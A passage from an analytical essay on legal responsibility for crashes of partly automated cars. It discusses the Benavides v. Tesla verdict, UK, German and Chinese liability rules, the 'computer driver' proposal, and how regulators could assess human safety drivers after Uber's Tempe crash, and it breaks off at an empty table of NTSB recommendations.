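Tesla's reply is strongest on braking. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, and few people would expect a car to stop while they are pressing it. Tesla's expert had also tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019. Judge Bloom excluded the expert's daylight tests at 25 mph as too unlike the crash, but allowed the night-time tests at about McGee's speed. Tesla challenged the plaintiffs to name any 2019 car that could have stopped at the junction, and Tesla says they never tried.

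Tesla's reply on driver monitoring is less convincing. Tesla says the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds, so the system registered him as being in control. But he spent some of that time feeling around on the floor for his phone, so Tesla's own data illustrate the plaintiffs' complaint about relying on a sensor in the wheel.

The warnings were also less timely than they sound. Tesla counted one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. According to the judge's order, one of them, issued 66 seconds before the crash, was a warning that the cruise control would not brake. McGee got no further warning until Autopilot switched itself off, more than a mile later.

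The lawyers also argued over Elon Musk's public statements. There was no evidence that McGee had heard or read any of them, so Tesla argued that they were irrelevant. They may still matter to the consumer-expectation test, which concerns what an ordinary buyer would expect, not what McGee believed. Tesla claimed that Musk never said its cars had the abilities that the plaintiffs said consumers expected. In September 2016, however, he had said that the radar would detect any large or dense object and start braking, even for "an alien spaceship". He did not say that this would work while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

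### Whether Autopilot made any difference

Even if Autopilot was defective, the plaintiffs had to prove that the defects helped cause the crash. Tesla argued that McGee's recklessness was the sole cause. It relied on cases such as *Kroon v. Beech Aircraft* (1980). By Tesla's account, an appeal court applying Florida law held in that case that a pilot's carelessness, not the aircraft's design, had caused a plane crash.

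The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that people drop phones in ordinary cars and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, accepted that it would be speculative to say McGee wouldn't have been handling his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable. She believed he had counted on the car to cover for him, though he hadn't testified to thinking that when he reached for the phone.

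Still, the plaintiffs didn't have to prove that McGee would never have touched his phone. A driver locked out of Autopilot for days after repeated strikeouts would have had to steer, and a driver who has to steer will usually look up sooner than one whose car is holding the lane. Cummings thought the changes in Tesla's later recall would probably have prevented the crash by suspending McGee from Autopilot. This is plausible, but it depends on a guess about McGee's habits.

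Judge Bloom left the matter to the jury. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reported that she found enough evidence that the defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries. She wrote that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

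Her reasoning shows why a company with good records of its drivers' behavior will find it difficult to argue superseding cause. The argument required that Tesla could not reasonably have foreseen McGee's inattention, but its own system had recorded him being inattentive 23 times. Although McGee had the last chance to prevent the crash, which lasted nine seconds, Tesla had three months to prevent it.

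### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, 2025). McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs (CBT News). The jury could still assign him a share of the responsibility, which reduced what Tesla owed.

The jury put the total loss at $129 million, a figure given by Hoodline (2026). Angulo's part of it was $70 million, which leaves $59 million for Benavides's death. Tesla had to pay 33% of each:

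| | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation in total | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.6 million |

The results match the $19.5 million that Carrier Management (2026) reports for Benavides's estate and the widely reported total of $243 million. The 33% applied only to compensatory damages. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so the jury set them for Tesla alone.

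McGee's 67% share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed by $86.4 million. Unless McGee's settlement was enormous, which is unlikely for a private motorist, Angulo and Benavides's family will bear most of that loss. In a state that lets innocent victims collect full compensation from either wrongdoer, Tesla would have had to pay the entire $129 million and then seek McGee's share from him.

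Compensation alone would put Tesla's share of the harm, *s* in the formula for when a company fixes a fault, at 0.33. With punitive damages, Tesla would pay almost twice the whole loss, which raises *s* to about 1.9. An award like this could more than restore the incentive that comparative fault takes away, but only if companies expect such awards often enough to plan for them.

### The ruling that upheld the verdict

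In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had indicated it would appeal.

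An appeal court might not have to decide whether McGee's fault should have ended the case, because Tesla also raised other grounds. It objected to the jury hearing about Musk's statements, other Autopilot crashes and Tesla's handling of the car's data after the crash. The plaintiffs had presented that handling as evidence of a cover-up, though by Tesla's account Judge Bloom had found no bad faith. Tesla also argued that it was entitled to a new trial if even one theory of defect lacked enough evidence, because nobody can tell which theory persuaded the jury. The braking theory seems the most vulnerable to that argument.

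The driver's share of fault might reduce the punitive damages Tesla owes as well as the compensation. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The $200 million punitive award is well under the cap if the cap is based on the full $129 million loss. Tesla says it should be based on the $42.6 million in compensation that the company has to pay, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

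Tesla wanted even larger cuts. It argued that compensatory damages should total no more than $69 million and that punitive damages, if allowed at all, should not exceed its share of that amount. Under those limits, it would pay about $46 million. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla wanted to avoid punitive damages in *Benavides*, and a recent Florida decision supported its position. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a state appeal court considered a death in a 2018 Model 3 and some of the same complaints about Autopilot. It held that the plaintiff could not seek punitive damages because the technology was state of the art and Tesla had warned drivers against misusing it. Before the *Benavides* trial, Judge Bloom distinguished *Banner*, partly because she saw more evidence in *Benavides* that Tesla knew of the danger and could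 have dealt with it. Tesla replied that the evidence was essentially the same. As Tesla describes it, the *Banner* court ruled on punitive damages and did not decide that drivers alone were responsible for such crashes.

### Cases that Tesla won or settled

Tesla has successfully blamed the driver before. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The claim in that case came from the driver's side, while *Benavides* was the first such case with a victim from outside the car.

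The difference may matter to juries. A driver who drinks and then sues the carmaker is asking to be paid for a risk he helped create, while Angulo and Benavides were standing beside a parked car and had not agreed to any risk. Legally, though, the same defect could have contributed to either crash, and jurors who feel less sympathy for drunk drivers might overlook a defect.

Many other claims against Tesla ended before trial because judges dismissed them or the company settled. A dismissal may mean that the driver was the sole cause, or that the plaintiffs lacked an expert or missed a deadline. Outsiders can learn even less from a settlement, since a company may pay to avoid a bad verdict or just to save legal fees.

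### The accelerator in Katy

The crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 is a good example of evidence for blaming the driver. A 2025 Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph limit and had to turn right at the junction where the street ended. Instead, it went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The system was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), not Autopilot. The NTSB reported in July that he had engaged it, then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The Next Web also reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough".

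A company using the supervision defence concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that its software drove badly, and argues that the human driver should have corrected it. The Katy case doesn't really fit that defence, because the data suggest that the driver caused the dangerous speed himself. Tesla can deny that its software was driving badly without having to claim that an ordinary person would have corrected it.

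McGee pressed his accelerator too, but never by more than 20%, and the automatic steering stayed on while he looked at the floor, so he and the car were sharing the driving. A company that answers every crash with "the driver was pressing the accelerator" would miss the difference between these two cases. The useful details are how far the driver pressed the pedal, for how long, and what the automation was still doing.

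Even the Katy evidence has gaps. The Next Web and Notebookcheck both wrote as if the NTSB had settled who was responsible, but its findings were preliminary and it had not determined the probable cause. The pedal reading shows that the accelerator was fully pressed, but not whether the driver meant to press it, mistook it for the brake, or slumped onto it after passing out, as his account might suggest. According to Notebookcheck, he faces a manslaughter charge, and the reason the pedal was pressed could decide that case. It matters less to whether the software drove the car at 70 mph.

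### Employees, owners and companies

Set side by side, the cases have gone worse for drivers in criminal courts and worst for a company in a civil one:

| Crash | Person at the wheel | What happened to that person | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Paid safety driver | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' probation | No charges; settled with the family |
| Gardena, 2019 | Private driver | Pleaded no contest to manslaughter; two years' probation and $23,000 restitution | Later recalled two million cars, after an investigation that included this crash |
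| Key Largo, 2019 | Private owner | 67% of the fault; settled with the plaintiffs | 33% of the fault; ordered to pay about $243 million |
| Katy, 2026 | Private driver | Charged with manslaughter | NTSB investigation still open in July 2026 |

Vasquez and Aziz Riad both received probation, but two plea bargains in different states can't establish that courts treat employees and private drivers alike. There are reasons to expect differences. Looking away is a clearer breach for someone trained and paid to watch the road, but Vasquez's employer, Uber, chose her hours, her route and whether anyone sat beside her. An employer is also usually liable for careless driving by employees at work, so in a civil claim Uber would have gained little from proving that Vasquez was negligent. Tesla doesn't employ its customers, so McGee's share of the fault saved it $86.4 million.

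The gap between drivers and companies also exists because a driver's fault is easier to prove. Prosecutors can point to a person who looked away and a victim who died seconds later. Proving a company's fault takes engineers, internal documents and years of argument, which civil claimants take on because they may win damages. In the Florida case, the verdict came six years after the crash.

*Benavides* establishes that a company can be liable even when the driver was seriously at fault and admitted it, so the driver is not always solely responsible. The jury held the distracted driver 67% responsible, but that percentage doesn't bind later juries, and the case concerned 2019 software under Florida law.

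None of these rulings involves a driver who was watching the road and reasonably waiting for the car to brake, which is the situation the supervision defence fits worst. Vasquez had a television programme streaming on her phone, and McGee was looking for his phone. A court judging an attentive driver would have to take seriously that a silent failure can leave about half a second to react, and the old cases would give it little guidance.

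Published verdicts may also give a misleading picture of the claims that settle. Suppose a company faces 20 claims, settles the 15 in which its own records look worst, and wins four of the five that go to trial. Anyone counting verdicts would find that juries blamed the driver 80% of the time, but would miss the 15 crashes for which the company was most responsible.

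## Deciding in advance who answers: statutes and proposed rules

A legislature can decide in advance who will be responsible for a crash, instead of leaving a jury to divide responsibility afterward. It can keep the human responsible at all times, whatever the software is doing, make the company responsible whenever the system is driving, or define when responsibility passes from the company to the human.

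Keeping the human responsible is simplest for police officers and victims, because they can always identify the person in the driver's seat. But it writes the moral crumple zone into law and weakens the company's reason to fix its faults. Making the company responsible works well for a car that never needs help from its occupants. A Level 3 car sometimes needs help, so the law must define when the person becomes responsible again. If responsibility shifted as soon as the car issued a takeover request, a company could escape liability by programming the car to issue one just before every crash.

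A country can also make one party subject to prosecution, require another to compensate the victim, and require a third to repair the software.

### Britain: a car that needs watching does not qualify

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a company answer for a car's driving, but only if the car can drive itself without a supervisor. The government may authorise a car only if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally on at least some roads. A car travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A company therefore can't answer the regulator's doubts by pointing to a watchful driver, because a car that needs one fails the test.

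Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person generally responsible for keeping the car up to the legal standard. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, such as running a red light, the government can order the entity to prevent a repeat, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. It can also suspend the authorisation. The entity commits a crime if it misleads the government about safety, and so does a senior manager who consents to or connives in this. This avoids some of the difficulty American prosecutors face in attributing a company's failings to anyone senior.

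The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the system drives. Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the part of the Act that deals with offences, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. This immunity can continue after the system stops driving. If the car hands back control one second before it crosses a red light, the user is guilty only if his own driving in that second fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

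Users keep their other duties. According to the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, they must stay awake, sober and in the driving seat. They do not have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when they need to take over driving, but they may not use a mobile phone.

Responsibility returns to the user through a "transition demand", a request from the car to take control by the end of a set "transition period". The government must make rules to secure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

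- anyone who might legally be in charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
- the period is long enough for the user to prepare and take control
- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally until the period ends
- the car gives another alert at the end of the period
- the car copes safely if the user does nothing.

Once the demand begins, the user keeps the immunity until the transition period ends. Even after that, the immunity survives if the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely with a user who didn't respond. Users also lose it if they tamper with the equipment so that the system runs outside its authorised conditions. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a car they have left badly parked.

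The burden of proof could cause trouble because a user who claims the immunity must prove that he was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, and the evidence for both will normally be in the car's data rather than his memory. If he argues instead that the car responded poorly to his failure to take over, he needs only enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

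Victims claim under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Its first part, *Automated vehicles* (2022), makes the car's insurer pay when a car that is driving itself causes or partly causes an accident. The injured person doesn't have to investigate the software before being paid. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is legally liable, including the manufacturer.

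A Level 2 car needs monitoring, so its owner remains an ordinary driver with no immunity, and the 2018 rules on self-driving cars don't apply. A safety driver is in the same position, because a prototype isn't travelling autonomously while someone is watching it in order to intervene. The testing company can't solve this by leaving the seat empty, because the Act makes it an offence to use a car with nobody in a position to control it, unless the car has authorisation and a licensed operator oversees the journey. If the safety driver is careless, the company, as the driver's employer, will usually be liable to the victim.

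Most of this does not yet apply in practice. The section defining the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act passed, and the government can't authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament in June that a consultation on the draft would stay open until September and that he planned to seek approval in 2027. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

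Britain also hasn't decided how long the transition period should last, so it isn't yet possible to say exactly when a user would become responsible. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least 10 seconds, and the British government has asked whether it should set its own minimum. The draft safety principles won't settle this, because the UK government's *Automated Vehicles* leaves the handover to other rules.

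### Germany: free to look away, but still the driver

Germany has had rules for Level 3 cars since 2017. Under the Road Traffic Act, as reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, the person who switches on the system remains the driver in law even while the software steers. He may turn his attention away from the traffic, but he must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car asks him to, or when he notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

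These duties can conflict. A driver who is lawfully reading a report may miss a change in the road that would be obvious to someone watching it. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, objected that the government's proposed rules shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver, according to a paper from the federal parliament (Deutscher Bundestag).

The car must signal that the driver needs to take over "with sufficient time reserve", but the Act doesn't specify how long that is. The consumer federation vzbv had complained in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the draft didn't define a timely request. Without a fixed period, the required time can vary with speed and road, but the driver has to find out in court whether he had enough.

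German law favors victims over drivers. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes two people who may have to pay. The keeper, normally the owner, is liable for harm from the car's operation whether or not anyone was at fault, and a software error is generally no excuse. The law presumes that the driver was at fault, but he can avoid liability by proving that he took proper care. The victim can claim directly from the car's insurer. The car must record when the system was on and when it requested a takeover, which helps to show whether the driver responded late or the software failed.

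The Level 3 rules do not give the owner of a Level 2 car the right to look away. If the car hits somebody while he is watching the road properly, he may rebut the presumption that he drove badly, but he is still liable as its keeper. The keeper of a test vehicle will usually be the testing company, so the company can't avoid paying the victim by showing that its safety driver should have braked.

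The same rule therefore makes a company pay for crashes caused by its own prototypes, but once the company sells the car, the customer and his insurer pay first and must prove a claim against the manufacturer to recover any of the money. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) argue that European liability rules place a heavy burden on owners of automated cars and discourage early purchases. Manufacturers can also escape criminal liability. Gless and Ligeti (2023) point out in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union* that Germany does not recognize corporate criminal liability. They think the EU should add rules on criminal liability to its technical standards for automated cars.

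For Level 4 cars in approved areas, Germany replaces the driver with a "technical supervisor", a person who watches from outside the car and can approve a manoeuvre or switch the system off. The car must manage without constant monitoring, bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches its limits, and refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, so the company can't treat the supervisor's attention as a substitute for working brakes. A victim who wants to hold the supervisor liable must prove a negligent or deliberate breach of duty, because the presumption of fault that applies to drivers doesn't apply to supervisors.

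In 2026 Germany amended the Road Traffic Act, partly to replace its outdated terms for these systems. The Bundesrat consented in May (*Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). Legal clarity evidently wasn't enough to create a market for Level 3 systems. Early that year, Mercedes and BMW had announced that they would drop their approved systems, the best known under the Level 3 rules, citing high costs and low demand.

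### China: switching on assistance does not replace the driver

In February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case about a drunk driver who had left the driving to an assistance system. The court held that such a system can't replace the human as driver, and that the person who switches it on is still performing the driving task and is responsible for it. Chinese courts are supposed to refer to guiding cases when deciding similar cases. Chinese law therefore treats the owner of a Level 2 car similarly to British and German law, at least in criminal law.

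The case is easy because a drunk man shouldn't have been in charge of any car. A court can convict him without deciding how automation affects a driver's responsibility. The case doesn't settle whether a sober driver who is watching the road is responsible, and it doesn't stop a company from agreeing to pay for the damage, as BYD has done.

China's 2021 national rules for road tests require a safety driver and describe the testing organisation as bearing the corresponding responsibility. For more advanced cars sold to the public, some cities have gone further than national law. Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules, if a car with a driver is at fault in a crash, the driver compensates the victim, even if the automation was in control. The driver can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the harm. Like the German system, this gives the victim someone to claim from before any dispute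 about the software is resolved.

### A computer driver

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated cars, propose a statute for American states in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024). The statute would create a legal fiction called the "computer driver", which would be negligent whenever it drove with less care than a court or jury would expect of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. Koopman explains in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) that the manufacturer would pay because it is the party that can make the system safer.

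The proposal changes what a victim has to prove. In an ordinary design defect claim, the victim's lawyers may need to examine the software, find an alternative design and pay experts to defend it. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, they could instead show that the car ran a stop sign and that a careful person would have stopped. The jury wouldn't need to know why the software did it, just as it can find a human driver negligent without knowing why the driver failed to stop.

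Koopman specifies a reasonable driver rather than an average one. If an average driver glances at a phone now and then, that doesn't excuse a similar lapse by a computer driver. A manufacturer also wouldn't defeat the claim by showing that its fleet has fewer crashes than human drivers do, just as a motorist with 30 years of safe driving still has to pay when she runs a red light.

Deciding when the human shares the blame is harder. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) divide the use of a car into four modes: conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing. In conventional mode a person drives and is responsible for the driving, while in autonomous mode the computer driver has that responsibility. A Level 2 owner is in supervisory mode, where the person and the computer can both be negligent. It makes sense to treat testing separately because the company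 chooses the prototype, the route and the person who watches the car.

For a period after the car asks for a takeover, the human could not be at fault as a matter of law. A company could therefore not reduce its damages by arguing that an unusually quick person would have taken the wheel. If the law has let the user look away, such a period is necessary because even a driver who gets a warning needs time to respond.

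Koopman names two rules for supervisory mode, both meant to keep the person from becoming a moral crumple zone, and one concerns effective driver monitoring. A company that relies on its customer to watch the road should have to check that he is doing so. If it doesn't, it would have a weak case for making him bear part of the loss. It would be hard to call the steering sensor in the Key Largo driver's car effective, since it failed to detect that he was searching for his phone.

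The other rule requires the person to intervene when he can reasonably be expected to know that he must. This would help a driver who waits for the car to brake at a stop sign, because his duty to override it would begin only when a reasonable supervisor would recognise the failure. It would not excuse a driver who sees the car accelerate towards a pedestrian and fails to intervene.

Widen and Koopman want these limits in a statute because they fear that arguments about the interaction between human and machine will otherwise become an "overbroad liability shield". If a company's system drove in a way that would plainly be negligent for a human, the company could defend itself by arguing at length about what the customer should have noticed.

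### Objections to the computer driver

Some lawyers will doubt that the law needs a new legal fiction. Soh (2020) argues in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles* that existing law can cover automated cars if courts understand control as influence over risks rather than over physical objects. On that view, a company can control the danger its car creates without driving it. Manufacturers are also already subject to product liability, and the Key Largo verdict shows that a driver's carelessness doesn't always defeat such a claim.

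That verdict is also a good argument for the proposal, because few people with a broken wrist or a dented door could afford such a long and technical case. Koopman would keep product liability for its usual role and use negligence for everyday crashes. Both are useful because a human standard can be too lenient for a machine. Suppose a car hits an obstacle in fog that no attentive human could have seen, but a cheap sensor that works in fog would have let the car stop in time. The computer driver wouldn't be negligent by the human standard, but the car might still have a defective design.

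Manufacturers could also repeat the objection that liability delays life-saving cars. The objection is stronger here because a fleet's good safety record would be no defence to liability for a single mistake.

Manufacturers have a better objection to the protected period. A user might look up at the first chime, see a stationary lorry, understand that the car isn't braking, and do nothing for several seconds because the law protects him. Most people would brake to save their own lives, but the rule shouldn't excuse someone who doesn't. A legislature could end the protection early when clear evidence shows that the user understood the danger. It would have to word this exception narrowly, or companies would claim in every case that the user must have understood.

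People also disagree about who should write the rules. In the United States, the federal government regulates a car's equipment, while states regulate drivers. Driving software is arguably both equipment and driver. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, hope that calling it a driver will keep responsibility for liability from shifting to the federal government. Manufacturers can fairly answer that 50 states might adopt 50 different protected periods, so a car's legal position would change at a state line even if it drove the same way.

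### A takeover request four seconds before a crash

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 60 mph on a motorway. Its user is awake and sober, and is watching a film on the built-in screen, as the rules allow. A lorry has been standing in the lane ahead for several minutes. Four seconds before impact, the car signals the user to take over. He does not respond, and the car hits the lorry without slowing. The lorry's driver is badly hurt.

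At the moment of the request, the car is about 107 metres from the lorry and needs about 45 metres to stop under hard braking. The user therefore has 2.3 seconds to look up, understand the danger and press the brake. Some people would have managed this, and in that sense he could have braked in time. Each set of rules treats that fact differently.

| Rules | Who pays the lorry driver | Position of the user | Position of the company |
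|---|---|---|---|
| UK, with a 10-second transition period | The car's insurer | Immune from offences arising from the driving | Faces penalties; must repay the insurer if legally liable |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | Presumed at fault unless he proves proper care | Must repay the insurer if it can prove a product claim |
| China, under Shenzhen's rules | The user, largely through insurance | Liable first, with a claim against the manufacturer for a defect | Pays if a defect caused the harm |
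| Widen and Koopman, with a 10-second protected period | The manufacturer | Cannot be at fault | Pays for the computer driver's negligence |

The table assumes that British ministers eventually authorise such a car and that both periods last 10 seconds. In Britain, the crash happens six seconds before the user would become responsible. The car was also required to keep driving safely during the transition period, and it didn't. If the authorised period were only three seconds, the user would lose his ordinary immunity one second before impact. He could still argue that the car had failed to respond safely when he didn't take over, and the fact that it didn't slow down would be strong evidence for him.

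In Germany, the result for the user depends on whether four seconds was a sufficient time reserve and whether his delay was careless. The recorded data would show when the car made its request, but a judge would decide whether that was soon enough. His best argument is that he was doing what the law allowed and that the lorry had been visible long enough for the car to warn him sooner. If the lorry had flashing lights and he had looked straight at it, he would find it harder to deny that the danger was obvious.

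Under Widen and Koopman's rules, the court would compare the car with an attentive human driver, who would have seen a lorry standing in the lane and slowed down. The user's failure to respond to the request would be irrelevant. In a state with ordinary comparative fault and no such statute, a jury could assign the user part of the fault for ignoring the request, and the manufacturer would pay less.

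A small change in the facts reverses some of these results. If the car asks for a takeover 12 seconds before impact, the British transition period and the American protected period both end two seconds before the crash, so the user can no longer rely on the time limit alone. The company does not automatically escape responsibility, because a British car must also cope with a user who does nothing, and an attentive human would still have stopped for the lorry.

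If the lorry shed its load too late for any attentive driver to stop, the German keeper's insurer would normally still pay, because the keeper's liability doesn't depend on anyone's mistake. Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, the computer driver would not have been negligent, so a victim who couldn't prove a defect would have to claim from the lorry's owner instead.

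## Deciding when human supervision may count as a safety measure

An official who approves a test programme or a consumer feature needs to know how many of the car's failures will get past its driver. The rate of uncaught failures is:

*f* × *m*

Here *f* is how often the car fails in a way that needs intervention, and *m* is the share of those failures that the driver misses through inattention or lack of time.

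Suppose an early prototype fails often but has an alert safety driver, while a much better car has a driver who has grown complacent:

| | Failures needing intervention | Share the driver misses | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | One per 1,000 miles | 1% | One per 100,000 miles |
| Improved car | One per 50,000 miles | 50% | One per 100,000 miles |

The engineers have made the car need help 50 times less often, but the public is no safer because the driver has become less alert. If the driver had stayed as alert as before, there would be one uncaught failure every 5 million miles. A company that reports only how rarely its car needs help therefore hasn't given enough information to calculate the risk, which also depends on how often the driver fails to respond.

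Not every uncaught failure ends in a crash. If human drivers have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, either car would do at least as well if no more than one in five of its uncaught failures led to such a crash. The official should include crashes caused by mistaken interventions in each car's total.

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* is right that better software can make supervision worse, so approval of one version shouldn't carry over automatically to the next. The essay points out that ordinary cruise control needs its driver so often that people stay alert. It concludes that some systems may be too good to test with a safety driver, but that none is too poor. The second claim goes too far, because a car that failed every mile would have an uncaught failure about every 100 miles even if its driver missed only 1% of failures.

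### Measuring the share that drivers miss

Companies can count interventions fairly easily, but a failure the driver misses may leave no obvious trace if it ends harmlessly. If a car runs a red light at an empty junction while its driver is looking down, nobody intervenes and no crash follows. To find such cases, the company has to search its recordings for uncorrected mistakes.

It also needs a lot of failures. If drivers catch 300 out of 300, the official can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1%. The early prototype would produce 300 failures in 300,000 miles, but the improved car would need 15 million miles, and its software would probably change many times over that distance.

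For a good car, the company therefore has to rely partly on simulators and on faults that instructors inject on a closed course. These tests tend to overstate how well drivers perform, so recordings of drivers' eyes on real roads are a useful check. Uber's operator in Tempe spent about a third of her trip looking down towards her phone, which is hard to reconcile with a driver missing only 1% of faults.

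Counts of interventions can mislead too. California requires companies to report each year how often the driver or the system switches the automation off during tests. The NTSB cites Koopman and Osyk's criticism that a company could improve its figures by letting the automation run closer to its limits before it is switched off. A falling count might mean that the software is better, or that drivers are stepping in later.

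The tests should also use the kinds of failure the car actually has. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* argues that the car's errors and the driver's should be reasonably independent, and that drivers may even be more careful in complicated situations, where the car is more likely to fail. This is plausible at a busy junction, but much less so in glare or darkness, which can make a hazard hard for both cameras and people to see.

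Suppose drivers miss 1% of failures in good light and 20% in bad light. If a tenth of the car's failures happen in bad light, drivers miss 2.9% overall. A company that tested drivers only in good light would expect the early prototype to have an uncaught failure every 100,000 miles, but the true figure would be about one every 34,000 miles.

### Conditions for approval, and Uber's second attempt

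Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and restarted nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The NTSB's account of what changed is a useful example of what an official might require:

| Condition | Tempe, March 2018 | Pittsburgh, from December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The car's behaviour leaves enough time to act | Speeds up to 45 mph | Speeds up to 25 mph |
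| Independent emergency braking stays on | Volvo's system off; Uber's software held back hard braking for a second | Volvo's system on; no action suppression |
| Operators are trained, rested and monitored | One operator; up to 10 hours' driving, with a break after 4.5 | Two operators; 4 hours in the driver's seat, with a break after 2; a chime for looking away |
| Somebody reviews the records | Infrequent checks, usually after a complaint | A supervisor receives a report when the chime sounds |
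| The company fixes or avoids known faults | Software did not expect jaywalkers | Software expects jaywalkers; short, slow route |

An official should first consider whether the driver would have time to act, because the other precautions can't help a driver who has no time. For each known failure, the official should work out how long the driver would have. If a failure typically leaves half a second, human supervision should not count as a safety measure against it.

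Driving slowly helps a lot when the hazard is visible. After Uber's car reached the straight road in Tempe at 45 mph, a driver had 2.6 seconds to start braking hard, but would have had 6 seconds at 25 mph. Driving slowly doesn't help a supervisor who waits to see whether the car will brake for a stop sign. Waiting leaves only 1.2 seconds at 25 mph, although a crash at that speed would have less than a third of the energy of one at 45 mph.

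Emergency braking should be independent of the driving software, since software that has failed to recognise a pedestrian may also fail to brake for her. Uber made Volvo's system work alongside its own by changing the frequency of its own radars and agreeing with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority. Uber also changed its own software so that it could brake to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't prevent, and so that braking force could build up four times as fast. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. Switching off Volvo's system didn't violate any federal safety standard, so officials who want such a system left on must make that a condition of approval.

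Uber's new training included at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, a written test, a driving test and annual recertification. One operator watched the road while the other recorded events on the tablet and helped keep watch. If the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a chime sounded and a supervisor received a report.

Some of these changes would have made little difference in Tempe. The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue and lack of training as factors. The chime would probably have mattered more. She looked down about six seconds before impact, so a chime three seconds later would have left her just under two seconds to start braking. It would also have sounded during her earlier long glances, and a supervisor could have taken her off the road before she reached Elaine Herzberg.

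Shift limits are still sensible, because another operator might be tired, though attention can fall well before a two-hour break.

Reviewing the records takes more staff than companies may expect. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, or about 16 operators per supervisor. If each operator drove for four hours a day, each supervisor would have about 64 hours of video to watch daily. Software that flags worrying moments makes the job possible, as long as somebody reviews them.

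An official should ask for completed records as well as written policies. Before the crash, Uber's policy was to drug-test operators when it hired them, at random, and after accidents, but it never tested the Tempe operator, even after the crash. Last month's gaze reports, with notes on what supervisors did about them, would be better evidence than a written policy. Uber moved its operational safety and training teams into a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

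After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and to keep a record of an object's past positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. This is encouraging, but the engineers had known about the crash for months, so an official should also want results from situations the engineers hadn't seen when they wrote the software.

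Until a fix is ready, the company can keep its cars off the affected roads or have people drive manually on them. Telling drivers about the fault helps, but it isn't enough if the fault leaves them little time to react.

A consumer feature needs stricter limits because its owner drives without a second operator, shift limit or supervisor. The company has to build substitutes into the car, such as a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and a restriction on where the feature will switch on. It should also fix faults sooner, since it can't brief customers about them each day.

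### Recommendations and voluntary standards

The NTSB (2019) made six recommendations after the Tempe crash. In August 2026, NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gave their status as follows:

| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
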